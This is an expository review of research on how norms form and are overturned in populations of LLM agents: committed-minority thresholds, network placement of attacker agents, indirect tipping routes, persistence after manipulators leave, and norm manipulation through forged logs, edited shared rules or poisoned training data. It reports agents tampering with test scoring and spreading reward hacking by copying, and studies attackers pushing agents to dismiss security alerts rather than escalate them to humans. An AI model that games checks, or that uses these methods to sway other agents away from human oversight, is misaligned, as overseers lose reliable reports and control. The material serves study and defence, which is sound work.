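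In all these experiments, the researchers decided what agents could do to each other. Moltbook, a social network designed for AI agents, is a less controlled setting. *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (Manik and Wang, 2026) analysed 39,026 posts and 5,712 comments from 14,490 accounts for signs that agents police one another's advice.

Manik and Wang counted a post as an instruction if it contained words such as "run", "must" or "how to", and 18.4 per cent of posts did. They also sorted comments by keyword, counting phrases such as "unsafe" or "don't do this" as norm enforcement and phrases such as "good idea" as endorsement. Most comments fitted no category, and endorsement was more common than enforcement. But enforcement made up a larger share of comments on instructions than on other posts, which they take as a sign of emerging social regulation.

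The evidence is limited. The data contain only about one comment for every seven posts, so most posts received no reply, and so no correction. Keyword matching can't distinguish a rebuke from a discussion of the topic, and replies of either kind are more likely to contain the word "risky" when the post is about running a program than when it is a poem. Manik and Wang also had no data on whether anyone followed the instructions, or whether the agents that received warnings changed what they posted.

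Human involvement weakens the inference further. Manik and Wang treat everything in the archive as the work of autonomous agents, but people set these agents up and can tell them what to write. People may also be able to post directly, since anyone with an account's key can post under its name. *Form Without Function* (2026), another study of behaviour on the site, cites a report by the security company Wiz on an exposed database containing millions of access keys, whose title describes Moltbook as "The AI Social Network Any Human Can Control". The archive is a fair record of what appeared on the site, but it doesn't show which warnings came from agents acting on their own, and no estimate of the human share is available to correct the figures.

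Even if agents had written every word, the warnings might not be a norm. Developers train models to caution users about risky commands, and a model that gives similar warnings on a forum may only be doing what it was trained to do. To show that agents maintain a norm of safe advice, researchers would need evidence that the warnings affect something the recipients act to protect, such as their standing on the site, and that reckless advice becomes more common when the warnings stop.

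### Enforcement without regard to content

As in Boyd and Richerson's model, these mechanisms work the same way whether the norm is good or harmful. In the metanorms game with *S* at 0.5 and everyone fully vengeful, a lone agent that stops punishing loses 81 points on average for each offence it overlooks. The loss is the same whether the group forbids theft or forbids reporting theft to a human supervisor. An agent that recognised the second norm as harmful would still do better by enforcing it, unless enough others stopped at the same time. Vallinder and Hughes raise a similar concern, that agents that learn to cooperate with each other might also learn to fix prices on behalf of rival firms.

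Sanctions can also fail while appearing to work. Anagnou and Salge warn that an LLM agent may apologise and carry on as before. They have not measured this, but they suggest a way to test it: experimenters could make the sanction harsher and record the agent's actions and words separately. If the apologies become more elaborate but the conduct stays the same, the sanction doesn't threaten anything the agent acts to protect. Other agents may have no such record of conduct. If they judge each other mainly by messages, a convincing apology could restore an offender's reputation and end the punishment even if its conduct hasn't changed, and the norm would appear from the log to be working.

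## How a committed minority overturns an established norm

An agent that breaks an established norm alone usually does worse as a result and returns to following it. But some agents may never return, because someone instructed or built them not to. A committed minority is a group of agents that promote one option whatever the others do. The critical mass is the smallest share of committed agents that makes the rest of the population switch. It roughly measures how many agents an outsider would have to control to change a norm.

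### Why a few stubborn agents can win

Suppose that a large population playing the classic naming game has long agreed on "bol", and a few agents start saying "tiv" at every meeting. The convention can then give way in four steps:

1. A committed agent says "tiv" to an ordinary agent. The meeting fails, and the listener adds "tiv" to its list.
2. Usually that agent's next partner says "bol". The meeting succeeds, the agent deletes "tiv", and the convention has lost nothing.
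3. Occasionally the agent hears "tiv" again first. It then deletes "bol" and starts saying "tiv" itself.
4. Each convert makes further conversions more likely. Other agents can win a convert back, but they can never win over a committed agent.

Let *b* be the share of agents that know only "bol", *a* the share of ordinary agents that know only "tiv", *m* the share that know both, and *p* the committed share. In a very large population where any two agents can meet,

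d*b*/d*t* = *m*² + *mb* − *ab* − *pb*

d*a*/d*t* = *m*² + *ma* − *ab* + 1.5*pm*

where one unit of time is a population round. In the first equation, the positive terms count, on balance, the agents that drop "tiv" and return to "bol". The negative terms count agents that knew only "bol" until they heard "tiv". Without the terms containing *p*, the two equations would be mirror images, and neither word would have an advantage.

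If 5 per cent of agents are committed, the population settles with about 89 per cent knowing only "bol", 5 or 6 per cent knowing both words and 1 per cent converted to "tiv". When the committed share is just under 9.8 per cent, only about 65 per cent still know "bol" alone. Above that share, the population settles only when everyone agrees on "tiv". Jierui Xie and colleagues found this threshold of about 10 per cent in 2011.

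They also found that the expected time to overturn the norm changes abruptly at the threshold. Below the threshold, a chance run of meetings can still overturn the norm in a finite population, but the expected time grows exponentially with the number of agents. Above it, the time grows only logarithmically. A measured critical mass therefore depends partly on how long the experiment runs, especially in small groups.

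A language-model agent can be approximated by a simple agent that says whichever word most of its last few partners said. In a very large population of these simple agents, the critical mass is larger when they have longer memories.

| Partners each agent remembers | Committed share needed |
|---|---|
| 3 | 11% |
| 5 | 17% |
| 9 | 22% |

An agent switches norms when several of its recent partners happen to be committed agents. If agents remember their last five interactions and 10 per cent of the population is committed, fewer than one agent in a hundred will remember mostly committed partners before anyone has switched. If 25 per cent is committed, about one in ten will, and those agents then help to convert the others. A longer memory makes it less likely that most remembered partners are committed.

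### One person in four

In 2018, Damon Centola and colleagues tested whether a committed minority could overturn an established norm among people. They let online groups agree on a name for a pictured face, then had planted participants insist on a different one. Minorities smaller than about 25 per cent failed, while larger ones usually persuaded most of the group to switch. Bin Tareaf places the threshold between 21 and 25 per cent, or between five and six people in a group of 24.

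The critical mass varies between human groups, so the 25 per cent figure doesn't apply everywhere. Ashery and colleagues note that theoretical models predict anywhere from 10 to 40 per cent, depending on their assumptions. Estimates from outside the laboratory vary even more. Some studies propose 30 to 40 per cent for conventions about gender in corporate leadership, but others attribute substantial linguistic or social change to minorities as small as 0.3 per cent. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) cites experiments from 2021 in which James Andreoni and colleagues predicted tipping points from measurable features of the group. AI populations are therefore unlikely to share a single threshold.

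### Committed agents among language models

In their third experiment, Ashery and colleagues returned to the letters Q and M. Groups of most of their models clearly tended to settle on M, making it the strong convention and Q the weak one. The team gave every agent a memory full of successful meetings on one letter, so that a convention was already in place. They then added agents that always said the other letter.

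A norm counted as overturned when agents agreed on the new letter in at least 95 per cent of meetings over the last three population rounds. The critical mass was the smallest number of committed agents that achieved this within 30 population rounds. With fewer committed agents, groups settled into a mixed state, because the committed agents never abandoned the new letter.

| Model | Group size | Committed agents needed to overturn M (strong) | Needed to overturn Q (weak) |
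|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48 | 6 (13%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

The zero means that the weak convention collapsed without an attacker. Llama 3.1 agents whose records contained only successful Q meetings began to say M almost at once, and the whole group switched. With the other three models, both conventions held when there was no attacker.

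The thresholds range from 2 per cent to 67 per cent, at which point the committed agents are no longer a minority, but part of this range comes from differences in the set-up. Llama 3 agents remembered only three meetings instead of five, which should make them easier to sway, and the team ran each of their tests three times instead of ten. The time limit for Llama 3 was also different: committed agents had as long to overturn the strong convention as it had taken to overturn the weak one. Llama 2 had been the slowest of the four models to form a convention, and its high thresholds may partly reflect that slowness, since a population that needs 40 rounds to switch conventions counts as unchanged if the test stops after 30.

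A single agent overturned Q in a group of 48, but a success rate above 95 per cent doesn't establish a flip by itself. If nobody else had switched, about 96 per cent of meetings would still have succeeded, because few of them involved the dissenter. The team also tracked how often agents said the new letter, which does distinguish a flip from a group that ignored its one dissenter.

Bin Tareaf ran a similar test with small open-weight models in groups of 24, with committed agents making up between 10 and 40 per cent of each group. A committed minority of 20 per cent overturned the convention in two models, and five models needed 30 per cent or more. In two others, committed agents never overturned it. Bin Tareaf points out that none of the seven thresholds falls within the human range of 21 to 25 per cent. This contrast is weaker than it sounds, because each threshold is only the smallest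 tested share that worked in at least half of the runs, so a model listed at 30 per cent might have needed slightly less.

In one run, six agents committed to a new word faced 18 others running on Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, all of which held the established convention. The group was evenly split at one point, and the new word had taken over completely after 162 interactions, or about 13 or 14 per agent. The others had chances to change when their word didn't match a committed agent's.

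### Why the weak convention falls first

A committed agent can only create failures. The effect of a failure depends on how the other agents respond, and a language model may respond differently depending on which word failed. Llama 3.1 agents, for example, were quicker to give up Q than M when a mismatch followed a success. Committed agents trying to replace Q with M therefore convert more agents in the same number of meetings, and those agents are harder to win back.

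Ashery and colleagues describe the strong convention as having a wider and deeper basin of attraction. It is wider because more starting points lead to it, and deeper because agents that stray from it are more likely to return. Agents following the weak convention try the alternative more readily, and each trial can prompt others. The results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet also fit this account. Its groups had shown only weak evidence of favouring M when they formed conventions freely, and overturning either letter took the same number of committed agents, five.

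A population's stability when undisturbed is a poor guide to how well it will resist an attack. Left alone on M, Llama 3 agents always stuck to it, while Llama 3.1 agents occasionally tried Q. But when the researchers added one agent committed to Q, the memories of some Llama 3 agents briefly contained only successful Q meetings, whereas Llama 3.1 agents strayed from M and then returned to it. Committed agents had to make up 42 per cent of a Llama 3.1 group to overturn M, but only 13 per cent of a Llama 3 group, although the comparison is inexact because the groups had different memory lengths.

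### Where the committed agents sit

In all these experiments, any agent could meet any other. In a real system, some agents may deal with hundreds of others and most with only a few. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, which showed how much fixed partners affect the speed of agreement, also measured the critical mass on networks. Passaro and colleagues used the same stored choice probabilities and eleven word pairs as before, with 10,000 agents in each population.

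Every ordinary agent began with five successful meetings on one word, and the committed agents always said the other. The researchers tested both words in each pair as the established norm. They ran each combination of model, word pair, network and committed share 200 times, then found the smallest committed share that flipped at least half of the runs, to within one percentage point or 100 agents. On networks where some agents had more partners than others, they placed the committed agents in the best-connected, random or least-connected positions.

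| Position of committed agents | Median needed on the most uneven network | Median needed on a more even network |
|---|---|---|
| Best connected | 260 (2.6%) | 640 (6.4%) |
| Random | 1,600 (16%) | 1,280 (12.8%) |
| Least connected | 3,490 (35%) | 1,540 (15.4%) |

On the uneven network, an attacker who can choose the best positions needs about a sixth as many agents as one who takes positions at random. Passaro and colleagues found no condition in which choosing the best-connected positions required more agents.

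Most of the difference disappears when committed agents are measured by their share of meetings instead of their share of the population. On the uneven network, an agent has 8.6 partners on average, but the best-connected 2.5 per cent have about 55 each. If every link carries the same number of meetings, those few agents fill 2.5 × 55/8.6 = 16 per cent of all places in meetings. The least connected agents have four or five partners each, so a group of them making up 35 per cent of the population fills about 17 per cent of the places. Agents in random positions fill a share equal to their share of the population, which is again 16 per cent. In all three cases, the median attack succeeds once committed agents fill roughly one-sixth of the places in meetings. If that is the right explanation, a few very talkative agents could overturn a norm just as a few very well-connected ones can.

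This attack only requires putting ordinary but stubborn agents in the right places. Passaro and colleagues stress that the attacker doesn't have to break into an agent or corrupt the messages agents exchange.

Results varied widely around the medians. When committed agents held the best-connected positions on the uneven network, the mean share needed was 9 per cent, more than three times the median, so some conventions were far harder to overturn. In seven cases where they held the least connected positions, the convention fell only when all 10,000 agents were committed. Llama populations abandoned "her" and "short" even with no committed agents, just as the smaller Llama 3.1 groups abandoned Q.

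### Why a well-mixed test can mislead

A developer might test a population in which any agent can meet any other and then deploy it on a network. For three of the four models, that test would often make the population look safer than it is, even if the attacker's agents are placed at random. The table gives the median number of committed agents, out of 10,000, needed to overturn the norm.

| Model | Convention under attack | Anyone can meet | Four fixed partners each |
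|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Strong | 1,660 | 1,220 |
| GPT-4o | Weak | 1,020 | 510 |
| Phi-4 | Strong | 2,880 | 1,280 |
| Phi-4 | Weak | 2,620 | 1,020 |
| QwQ-32B | Strong | 4,350 | 4,220 |
| QwQ-32B | Weak | 2,300 | 700 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Strong | 2,370 | 3,070 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Weak | Under 100 | Under 100 |

A likely reason is that fixed partners concentrate the pressure on some agents. If a tenth of the agents are committed and any agent can meet any other, every agent meets a committed partner about a tenth of the time. If each agent has only four partners, about 5 per cent of agents will by chance have two or more committed partners. Those agents meet the new word in at least half of their meetings for as long as the network lasts. Once they switch, they put the same kind of pressure on their other partners.

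Llama 3.1 70B departs from this pattern. Its strong conventions were hardest to overturn when each agent had four fixed partners, and easiest when any agent could meet any other. The network made no significant difference for its weak conventions, since between 1 and 32 committed agents were enough in six of the nine word pairs that had a convention to overturn. Fixed partners had also helped Llama populations reach agreements that they couldn't reach otherwise, so they may help a convention both form and last. QwQ's strong conventions showed no clear trend. Without knowing the model, a developer can't tell whether a test in which any agent can meet any other will overestimate or underestimate how easily a convention can be overturned.

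Whichever model is tested, a well-mixed test can't show that some positions in a network are much more valuable to an attacker than others, because all positions in such a test are equivalent.

### Going by way of a third convention

When a population has only two words to choose from, an attacker has one possible route. *Indirect tipping*, which Flint, Aiello and colleagues published in September 2026, examines the indirect routes that may exist when there are more options. Suppose that a population of 1,000 agents uses convention A and an attacker wants it to use C. The numbers in this example are invented to show the logic.

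| Step | Committed agents needed |
|---|---|
| From A straight to C | 400 |
| From A to B | 150 |
| From B to C | 200 |

An attacker with 200 agents can't move the population directly from norm A to norm C, but can use them to promote norm B until everyone has switched, and then to promote C. Because the attacker reuses the same agents at each step, a route requires only as many agents as its most demanding step, not the sum across all steps.

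A detour through an intermediate convention helps an attacker only if the critical mass depends on both the convention under attack and the one replacing it. Evidence from language models makes this plausible, since the agents respond to particular combinations of words in their records. A detour could be even easier if the intermediate convention were unstable. Llama 3.1 groups drifted from Q to M on their own, so an attacker who wanted M would only have had to move a group to Q.

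Moving a population to convention C by way of B takes longer than moving it directly, and it gives observers a chance to notice the first switch. But B may look harmless, and a defender who guards only against a direct move to C may not worry about it. Passaro and colleagues acknowledge that larger sets of conventions can open indirect routes that change how difficult an attack is, an effect their two-word tests could not measure.

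### From letters to norms that matter

An arbitrary word can have serious consequences. The OpenAI agents that used a message board while tampering with a test's scoring developed conventions around terms such as "STOP" and "VETO". Baronchelli (2026) recounts in *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems* that these terms came to affect what the agents did. A minority that changed what such a word required would therefore change the agents' behavior. But a committed-minority threshold measured with arbitrary labels such as Q and M may not apply to such a population.

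The original prompt made agents unusually easy to sway. It described a single partner, so an agent that met a committed agent had reason to think its partner had changed its mind, and to follow along. An agent that knew it was meeting many different partners could attribute an odd choice to one unusual partner. If it could also recognise individuals, it might learn to discount the choices of committed agents.

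The naming game also requires agents to choose a word from a short list at every meeting, and they lose points for every mismatch, so they can't simply ignore the committed minority. *AI agents in the wild spontaneously develop shared vocabularies* (2026) tracked names across more than 2.5 million messages in simulated towns, grid worlds and a public social network. Agents coined many names, but few became shared, and adoption was highest near the agent that had coined the name. Repeating a word may therefore not be enough to spread it when other agents have no need to match.

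Some populations don't last long enough to settle into habits. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Albore and Garcia, 2026) studied thousands of agents that used a small public wiki to help one another pass a timed test. Each agent existed for about an hour and remembered nothing afterwards. A critical mass measured as a share of agents means little when the whole population is replaced every hour and only its writing remains.

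The largest gap concerns what agents gain or lose by switching. Q and M were worth the same number of points, so an agent lost nothing by switching once its partners had switched. Suppose instead that an agent loses 60 points each time it uses the new word. With the original rewards of 100 points for a match and −50 for a mismatch, switching then raises its expected score only if more than 70 per cent of partners will say the new word. An agent that remembers five partners must see four of them use the new word, rather than three, before it switches. In the simple model of remembered partners, that raises the critical mass from 17 per cent to about 40 per cent. If the new word brings a bonus of 60 points instead, two partners out of five are enough, and the critical mass falls to about 3 per cent.

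Punishing agents that try a new norm protects the old one, as the cost does in this example. But committed agents can punish too, and an attacker might need fewer of them if they punished agents for following the old norm.

Experiments on cheating suggest that a norm may change under little pressure when agents benefit from the change. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents running on six frontier models, in which agents could pass an automated check without doing the task properly. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone cheated 94 per cent of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest.

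These agents weren't trying to match anyone, so the cheating was not a convention, and the experiments did not measure a critical mass. But they used much stronger models than the naming games did and tested a behaviour that developers care about, and one visible example was often enough to prompt cheating. The critical masses found in naming games could therefore be far too high for a norm that agents have a reason to abandon, and could also be too low for one they have a reason to keep.

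## Whether a manipulated norm lasts after the manipulators leave

An attacker who has overturned a norm may withdraw, or a defender may find the committed agents and remove them. If the population then returns to its old norm, the attacker has to keep agents in place for as long as the change is meant to last; otherwise, a short attack is enough.

Conventions with nothing at stake usually last. Ashery and colleagues found that a group that has settled on a letter generally keeps it indefinitely, so a group that attackers had moved to another letter would seldom have a reason to go back. Whether a convention lasts also depends on the network. With no attacker present, Llama 3.1 70B populations in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* abandoned "her" only when agents had fixed partners.

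Agents usually have preferences about norms that matter, and two studies of such cases reached different results. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) found that a group can keep an opinion it would not have chosen, even after the agents that pushed the group towards it have left. *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (Magistrali and Shani, 2026) found that average behaviour drifted back after the manipulators left.

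### When a group has two stable states

De Marzo and colleagues gave groups of 50 agents a choice between two opinions. As in the earlier majority-following experiments, one agent at a time saw everyone else's current opinion and chose its own. The agents had no memory and received no reward. The team tested nine models on 100 pairs of opinions. Most of the pairs were political, but a few were not, such as tea or coffee.

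With meaningless labels, the majority force *β* had been enough to describe the agents' choices. Real opinions needed a second number, the bias *h*:

*P*(*m*) = ½{tanh[*β*(*m* + *h*)] + 1}

As before, *m* is the first opinion's lead over the second, and *P*(*m*) is the chance that an agent picks the first. A positive *h* has the same effect as extra supporters for the first opinion. With *h* = 0.3, an agent facing an even split behaves as an unbiased agent would if 65 per cent of the group held the first opinion.

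Suppose that *β* is 2 and that 90 per cent of the group holds the second opinion, which the agents like less, when the attackers leave. If *h* is 0.1, an agent picks the first opinion 5.7 per cent of the time. That is below the 10 per cent who still hold that opinion, so its support shrinks further, and the group settles with about 97 per cent on the second opinion. If *h* is 0.3, an agent picks the first opinion 11.9 per cent of the time, so its support grows and the group recovers.

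The boundary between the two cases follows from the condition for a resting point, *m* = tanh[*β*(*m* + *h*)]. When the bias is weak, this equation has three solutions: a stable state on each side and an unstable one between them, which is the tipping point. As the bias grows, the tipping point moves towards the disfavoured state until the two merge and vanish. At that moment the curve on the right just touches the straight line on the left, so their slopes are equal:

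*β*(1 − *m*²) = 1, which gives |*m*| = √(1 − 1/*β*)

Putting this back into the first equation gives the largest bias at which a second stable state can exist:

*h*_c = √(1 − 1/*β*) − artanh(√(1 − 1/*β*))/*β*

For *β* = 2, this is 0.707 − 0.881/2, or about 0.27. It falls to 0.14 for *β* = 1.5 and rises to 0.43 for *β* = 3. At *β* = 1 or below, there is never a second state.

This two-state region contained more than 60 per cent of the opinion pairs for Google's Gemma 3 27B, about 60 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 30 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. De Marzo and colleagues describe the pattern for the other six models without giving percentages. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B followed the majority less and had fewer such pairs, while Qwen3 32B followed it more.

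The boundary was tested by starting groups with 95 per cent of agents on the disfavoured opinion, using 20 pairs per model and ten runs per pair. Groups inside the region mostly kept that opinion, and groups outside it returned to the favoured one.

De Marzo and colleagues call the disfavoured state "misaligned", by which they mean only that the group would have chosen the other option if it had started evenly split. A group stuck on coffee despite a bias for tea would count as misaligned. The region also depends on the prompt. The curve stayed S-shaped across five wordings of the prompt, but *β* and *h* changed enough to move some pairs across the boundary.

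### A shift that outlasts its cause

Physicists use the term hysteresis when a group's state depends on its past as well as its present conditions. The standard example is a magnet that stays magnetised after the outside field is removed. De Marzo told ScienceAlert that reversing the conditions that caused such a shift "does not simply undo it".

The team added stubborn agents to groups of Gemma 3 27B agents and later withdrew them. Without stubborn agents, groups that started evenly split between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification" always chose self-identification. But after 35 stubborn agents had argued for biological sex classification and left, the 50 regular agents stayed with it. When the choice was between renewable and non-renewable energy, even 225 stubborn agents produced only a temporary change.

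These attacks were large, with the 35 stubborn agents making up 41 per cent of all agents. De Marzo and colleagues report that fewer than 10 per cent can suffice for some pairs, and derive a formula for the number needed. The table gives this number for 50 regular agents with *β* = 2.

| Bias *h* | Stubborn agents needed to tip the group against its bias | After they leave | Stubborn agents needed to bring it back |
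|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 15 | Group stays tipped | 6 |
| 0.3 | 27 | Group recovers | None |

Restoring the first group takes fewer agents than tipping it did, because the bias now helps the defender. But the defender still has to act, because removing the attackers leaves the manipulated norm in place.

In another test, the researchers shifted in steps from 30 stubborn agents holding one opinion to 30 holding the other, then back again. With the same number of stubborn agents, the group could hold either opinion, depending on the direction of the change. Part of this difference may be a delay in the group's response, since each step allowed only about one and a half updates per agent. The runs that started from a 95 per cent majority are better evidence that an opinion can last, because those groups kept their initial majority without any stubborn agents.

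### Forecasting an attack from quiet logs

Magistrali and Shani had twelve Llama 3.1 8B agents judge a security alert about a data transfer to a backup vendor. Each agent chose whether to escalate the alert to a human or dismiss it. As in the naming game, agents met in random pairs, earned points for making the same choice and remembered their last five meetings. After 15 rounds without attackers, Magistrali and Shani replaced some of the agents with attackers that always dismissed the alert.

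The researchers wanted to predict the effect of an attack from the quiet rounds alone. Their method has four steps:

1. From the quiet logs, work out *g*(*d*), the average chance that an agent dismisses the alert when *d* of its last five partners did.
2. Suppose that honest agents dismiss at rate *m* and that *k* of the *N* agents are attackers. A remembered partner then dismissed with probability *φ* = [(*N* − *k*)*m* + *k*]/*N*.
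3. Treat the five memories as independent draws with probability *φ*, and average *g*(*d*) over them.
4. Find the *m* that reproduces itself, so that honest agents who dismiss at that rate create memories that lead them to dismiss at the same rate.

With four attackers, for example, the forecast dismissal rate is 65.4 per cent. At that rate, 77 per cent of remembered choices are dismissals, and for that share the curve gives the same dismissal rate of 65.4 per cent. Magistrali and Shani fixed the forecasts before running the attacks.

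| Attackers among 12 agents | Predicted dismissal by honest agents | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 59.9% | 60.6% |
| 4 | 65.4% | 65.8% |
| 5 | 68.0% | 68.5% |

Without attackers, the rate was about 53 per cent. The forecasts were very close, with an average error of 0.6 percentage points, compared with 2.9 for a constant guess of 65 per cent. The official test was lenient, though. It allowed an error of 5 points, and the constant guess would also have passed. For groups of 24 and 48, the same curve's forecasts were within 5 points but consistently a little too high.

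Testing one agent on invented histories was less informative than watching agents interact, and it overestimated the quiet group's dismissal rate by 18 points.

### What happened when the attackers left

For a second alert, in which one minor log line was missing, Magistrali and Shani published the whole response curve.

| Dismissals among the last five partners | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
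| Chance that the agent dismisses | 21% | 22% | 27% | 35% | 49% | 66% |

An agent whose last five partners all dismissed the alert still escalates it a third of the time, so unanimous dismissal can't sustain itself. If every agent dismissed the alert at first and no attackers remained, the curve implies that the dismissal rate would fall to 66 per cent, then 41, 29 and 26, as each set of memories replaced the last. It would settle at about a quarter, where it was before the attack.

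For the main alert, the team replaced six attackers with new honest agents after either 5 or 30 rounds of attack, with eight runs of each. After another 30 rounds, the average dismissal rate was 52.9 per cent following the short attack and 53.1 per cent following the long one, compared with 52.9 and 54.3 per cent before the attacks. Individual runs returned to their starting levels less consistently, with only five of the eight in each set ending within 5 points of where they began.

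Magistrali and Shani also counted how often a group was "captured", meaning that at least three quarters of honest agents had dismissed the alert in their latest choice at the end of three rounds in a row. They waited until six attackers had captured a group, then tried one of three remedies: replacing the attackers, turning them into honest agents, or removing them, which left only six agents. They tested each remedy in four runs. Every group stopped being captured within nine rounds, but all four groups whose attackers had been removed were captured again between rounds 48 and 56.

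This doesn't show that the attack had created a second stable state, because groups that no one had attacked sometimes met the criterion too, and a group of six fluctuates more than a group of twelve. Still, all four returns came within nine rounds of one another, which is odd, and four runs are too few to explain why.

The argument for a single stable state is also uncertain. It relies on an upper bound on how much the group's response can amplify a change in its own behaviour. If that bound is below 1, groups that start at different levels must converge. The estimate was 0.904, but its uncertainty range of 0.78 to 1.02 includes values above 1, and it depended on the 185 decisions in which agents remembered five dismissals. Logs from quiet periods contain few such memories. In a simulated population built to have two stable states, the method predicted persistence when the logs covered the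 steep part of the curve and missed it when they didn't. An auditor could therefore wrongly conclude that a population has no tipping point because it has never come near one.

### Letting agents see each other's reasons

Agents might be harder to sway if they can see why their honest peers escalated an alert. With three attackers and the missing-line alert, dismissals rose from 26 to 47 per cent when agents could not see these reasons, and went from 43 to 41 per cent when they could. Showing the reasons removed the attack's effect, but it also raised dismissals before the attack began, so the final rates differed by only 6 points.

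For the main alert, Magistrali and Shani ran each group from the same starting point both with and without six attackers. They also ran a control that replaced the honest agents' reasons with random words of the same length.

| What agents saw of honest peers' reasons | Dismissal without attackers | Dismissal with attackers | Attacked groups captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 55.9% | 69.9% | 6 of 6 |
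| Real reasons | 62.0% | 64.8% | 6 of 6 |
| Random words | 37.1% | 51.0% | 1 of 6 |

Real reasons cut the effect of the attack from 14 points to 3, but every group was still captured, on average slightly sooner than with no reasons. The reasons had moved the group closer to the threshold before any attacker arrived. In an earlier comparison, however, visible reasons delayed capture. Visible reasons may weaken an attacker's influence, but they are not a dependable defence.

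An explicit rule worked much better. When company policy forbade dismissing an alert with a missing record, dismissals stayed at about 1 per cent with six attackers that gave no arguments and rose to 5 per cent with attackers that argued their case. In De Marzo and colleagues' terms, the rule acts like a bias so large that a second state cannot exist.

### Why the two answers differ

The experiments differed in almost every respect that could matter.

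| | De Marzo and colleagues | Magistrali and Shani |
|---|---|---|
| What an agent sees | Everyone's current opinion | Its last five meetings |
| Regular agents | 50 | 12 before the attack |
| Models | Nine | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Task | Choose an opinion | Judge evidence in an alert |
| Reward for matching | None | 100 points, or −50 for a mismatch |
| Temperature (randomness of answers) | 0.2 | 0.7 |

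The model used is the most likely explanation for the studies' different results. Llama 3.1 8B also recovered in De Marzo and colleagues' experiment, on the same gender question where Gemma 3 27B did not, so the two studies agree on the model they share. De Nobili (2026), in *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, found weak conformity in the same model when agents on a grid saw only their four neighbours' answers. At the least random setting, his estimates imply that an agent would give its preferred answer 94 per cent of the time even if all four neighbours disagreed.

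Seeing only a few partners could also remove a second state, because a small sample makes the majority harder to detect. If unbiased agents apply the S-shaped curve to five remembered partners instead of the whole group, the effect depends on *β*. With *β* = 1.2, the group's response to a small majority falls from 1.2 times the majority's size to just under 1 times, and the second state disappears. With *β* = 2, the response falls only to 1.3 times, and both states remain. A limited view therefore matters most when conformity is already weak. It can't be the whole explanation, since naming-game agents also remember five random partners and many of their conventions persist.

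The reward for matching does not explain the recovery either, because it should have made a tipped group more likely to stay tipped. The task could matter more, because the agents see the alert's evidence in every round and it keeps leading them to the same judgement, whereas no letter in a naming game is inherently better than another.

Temperature is harder to rule out. In *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, Okawa (2026) had groups of GPT-4.1 Nano agents debate which stocks to buy. Below a temperature of about 0.5, the groups quickly locked into portfolios weighted towards the United States, while higher temperatures made them more resistant to this. De Marzo and colleagues saw little change between 0.1 and 0.5, but did not test 0.7. When Magistrali and Shani recalculated their bound for lower temperatures, it rose to 1.03 at 0.5 and 1.19 at 0.2. Once the bound is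 above 1, their argument no longer excludes a second state, though it doesn't prove that one exists.

Group size probably affects how long a group stays in a second state more than whether that state exists. In a small group, a run of unlikely choices can carry the agents back over the tipping point. De Marzo and colleagues also found that bias tended to weaken in larger groups while the majority force held steady or rose, which would make persistence more likely. In earlier work, they found that the majority force usually weakened with group size when the labels were meaningless, so this trend may not hold for other models or tasks.

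### An experiment that could decide

The most informative test would separate the two leading explanations, the model and the information agents see, by testing them in combination. Researchers would give Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 27B the same borderline alert, once with a list of everyone's current choices and once with only the last five meetings, and keep the temperature, group size and rewards the same. If the model matters, Gemma groups should keep the manipulated norm after the manipulators leave in both conditions, and Llama groups in neither. If the information matters, groups of both models should keep the norm with the full list and recover without it. Further runs could then change the temperature, reward and task one at a time.

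Each version should start some groups with everyone escalating and others with everyone dismissing, with no attackers present. If the groups converge, there is one stable state. If they stay apart, there may be a second stable state, or the groups may be converging slowly. To distinguish these, researchers should repeat the test with larger groups, because the time a group stays in a second stable state grows very quickly with group size, whereas the time a slow recovery takes need not. A final set of runs would add attackers and then remove them, to check that an attack can move a group into the second state.

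Each model would need an alert that it doesn't always answer the same way, and finding one would take some work. Magistrali and Shani found that models from the Qwen, Gemma and Phi families gave almost the same answer every time to nearly every alert, which leaves little influence to measure.

The researchers should also measure conformity in the setting they want to predict. Dongxu Yang's *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?* (2026) estimates how far an agent moves towards a neighbour's opinion when that opinion changes, and concludes that a value measured in one kind of interaction can't be assumed to hold in a group with many neighbours. De Nobili's method extracts both conformity and bias from ordinary logs, so the researchers could use the same runs to make the prediction and test it.

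## How messages, shared memory and false signals change norms

A committed minority changes a norm by repeatedly acting on its alternative, so it needs enough agents to account for a sizable share of everyone's interactions. A manipulator who can change what agents believe about the group may need only one agent, or none. Social norms, as Bicchieri describes them, depend on beliefs about what others do and what they expect, and either belief can be false. A manipulator can also tamper with the sources agents learn norms from, such as shared files and training data.

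Suppose a firm's agents handle refunds and have a norm of asking a human before paying out more than $100. A manipulator could weaken this norm in four ways.

| What the manipulator changes | Invented example |
|---|---|
| What agents believe others do | A forged activity log shows most agents paying large refunds without asking |
| What agents believe others approve of or punish | Forged messages show colleagues complaining about agents that ask |
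| A memory or rule file that many agents read | Someone edits the limit in the shared instructions from $100 to $1,000 |
| The training that agents share | Someone adds training records in which agents never ask |

### A wrong answer or a changed norm

An agent that pays a large refund because of a forged log has made a mistake, but the norm may be intact. The norm has changed only if agents keep paying large refunds without asking after the forgeries stop. The best evidence would be the same behaviour in agents that never saw a forged log, because they must have picked it up from the others.

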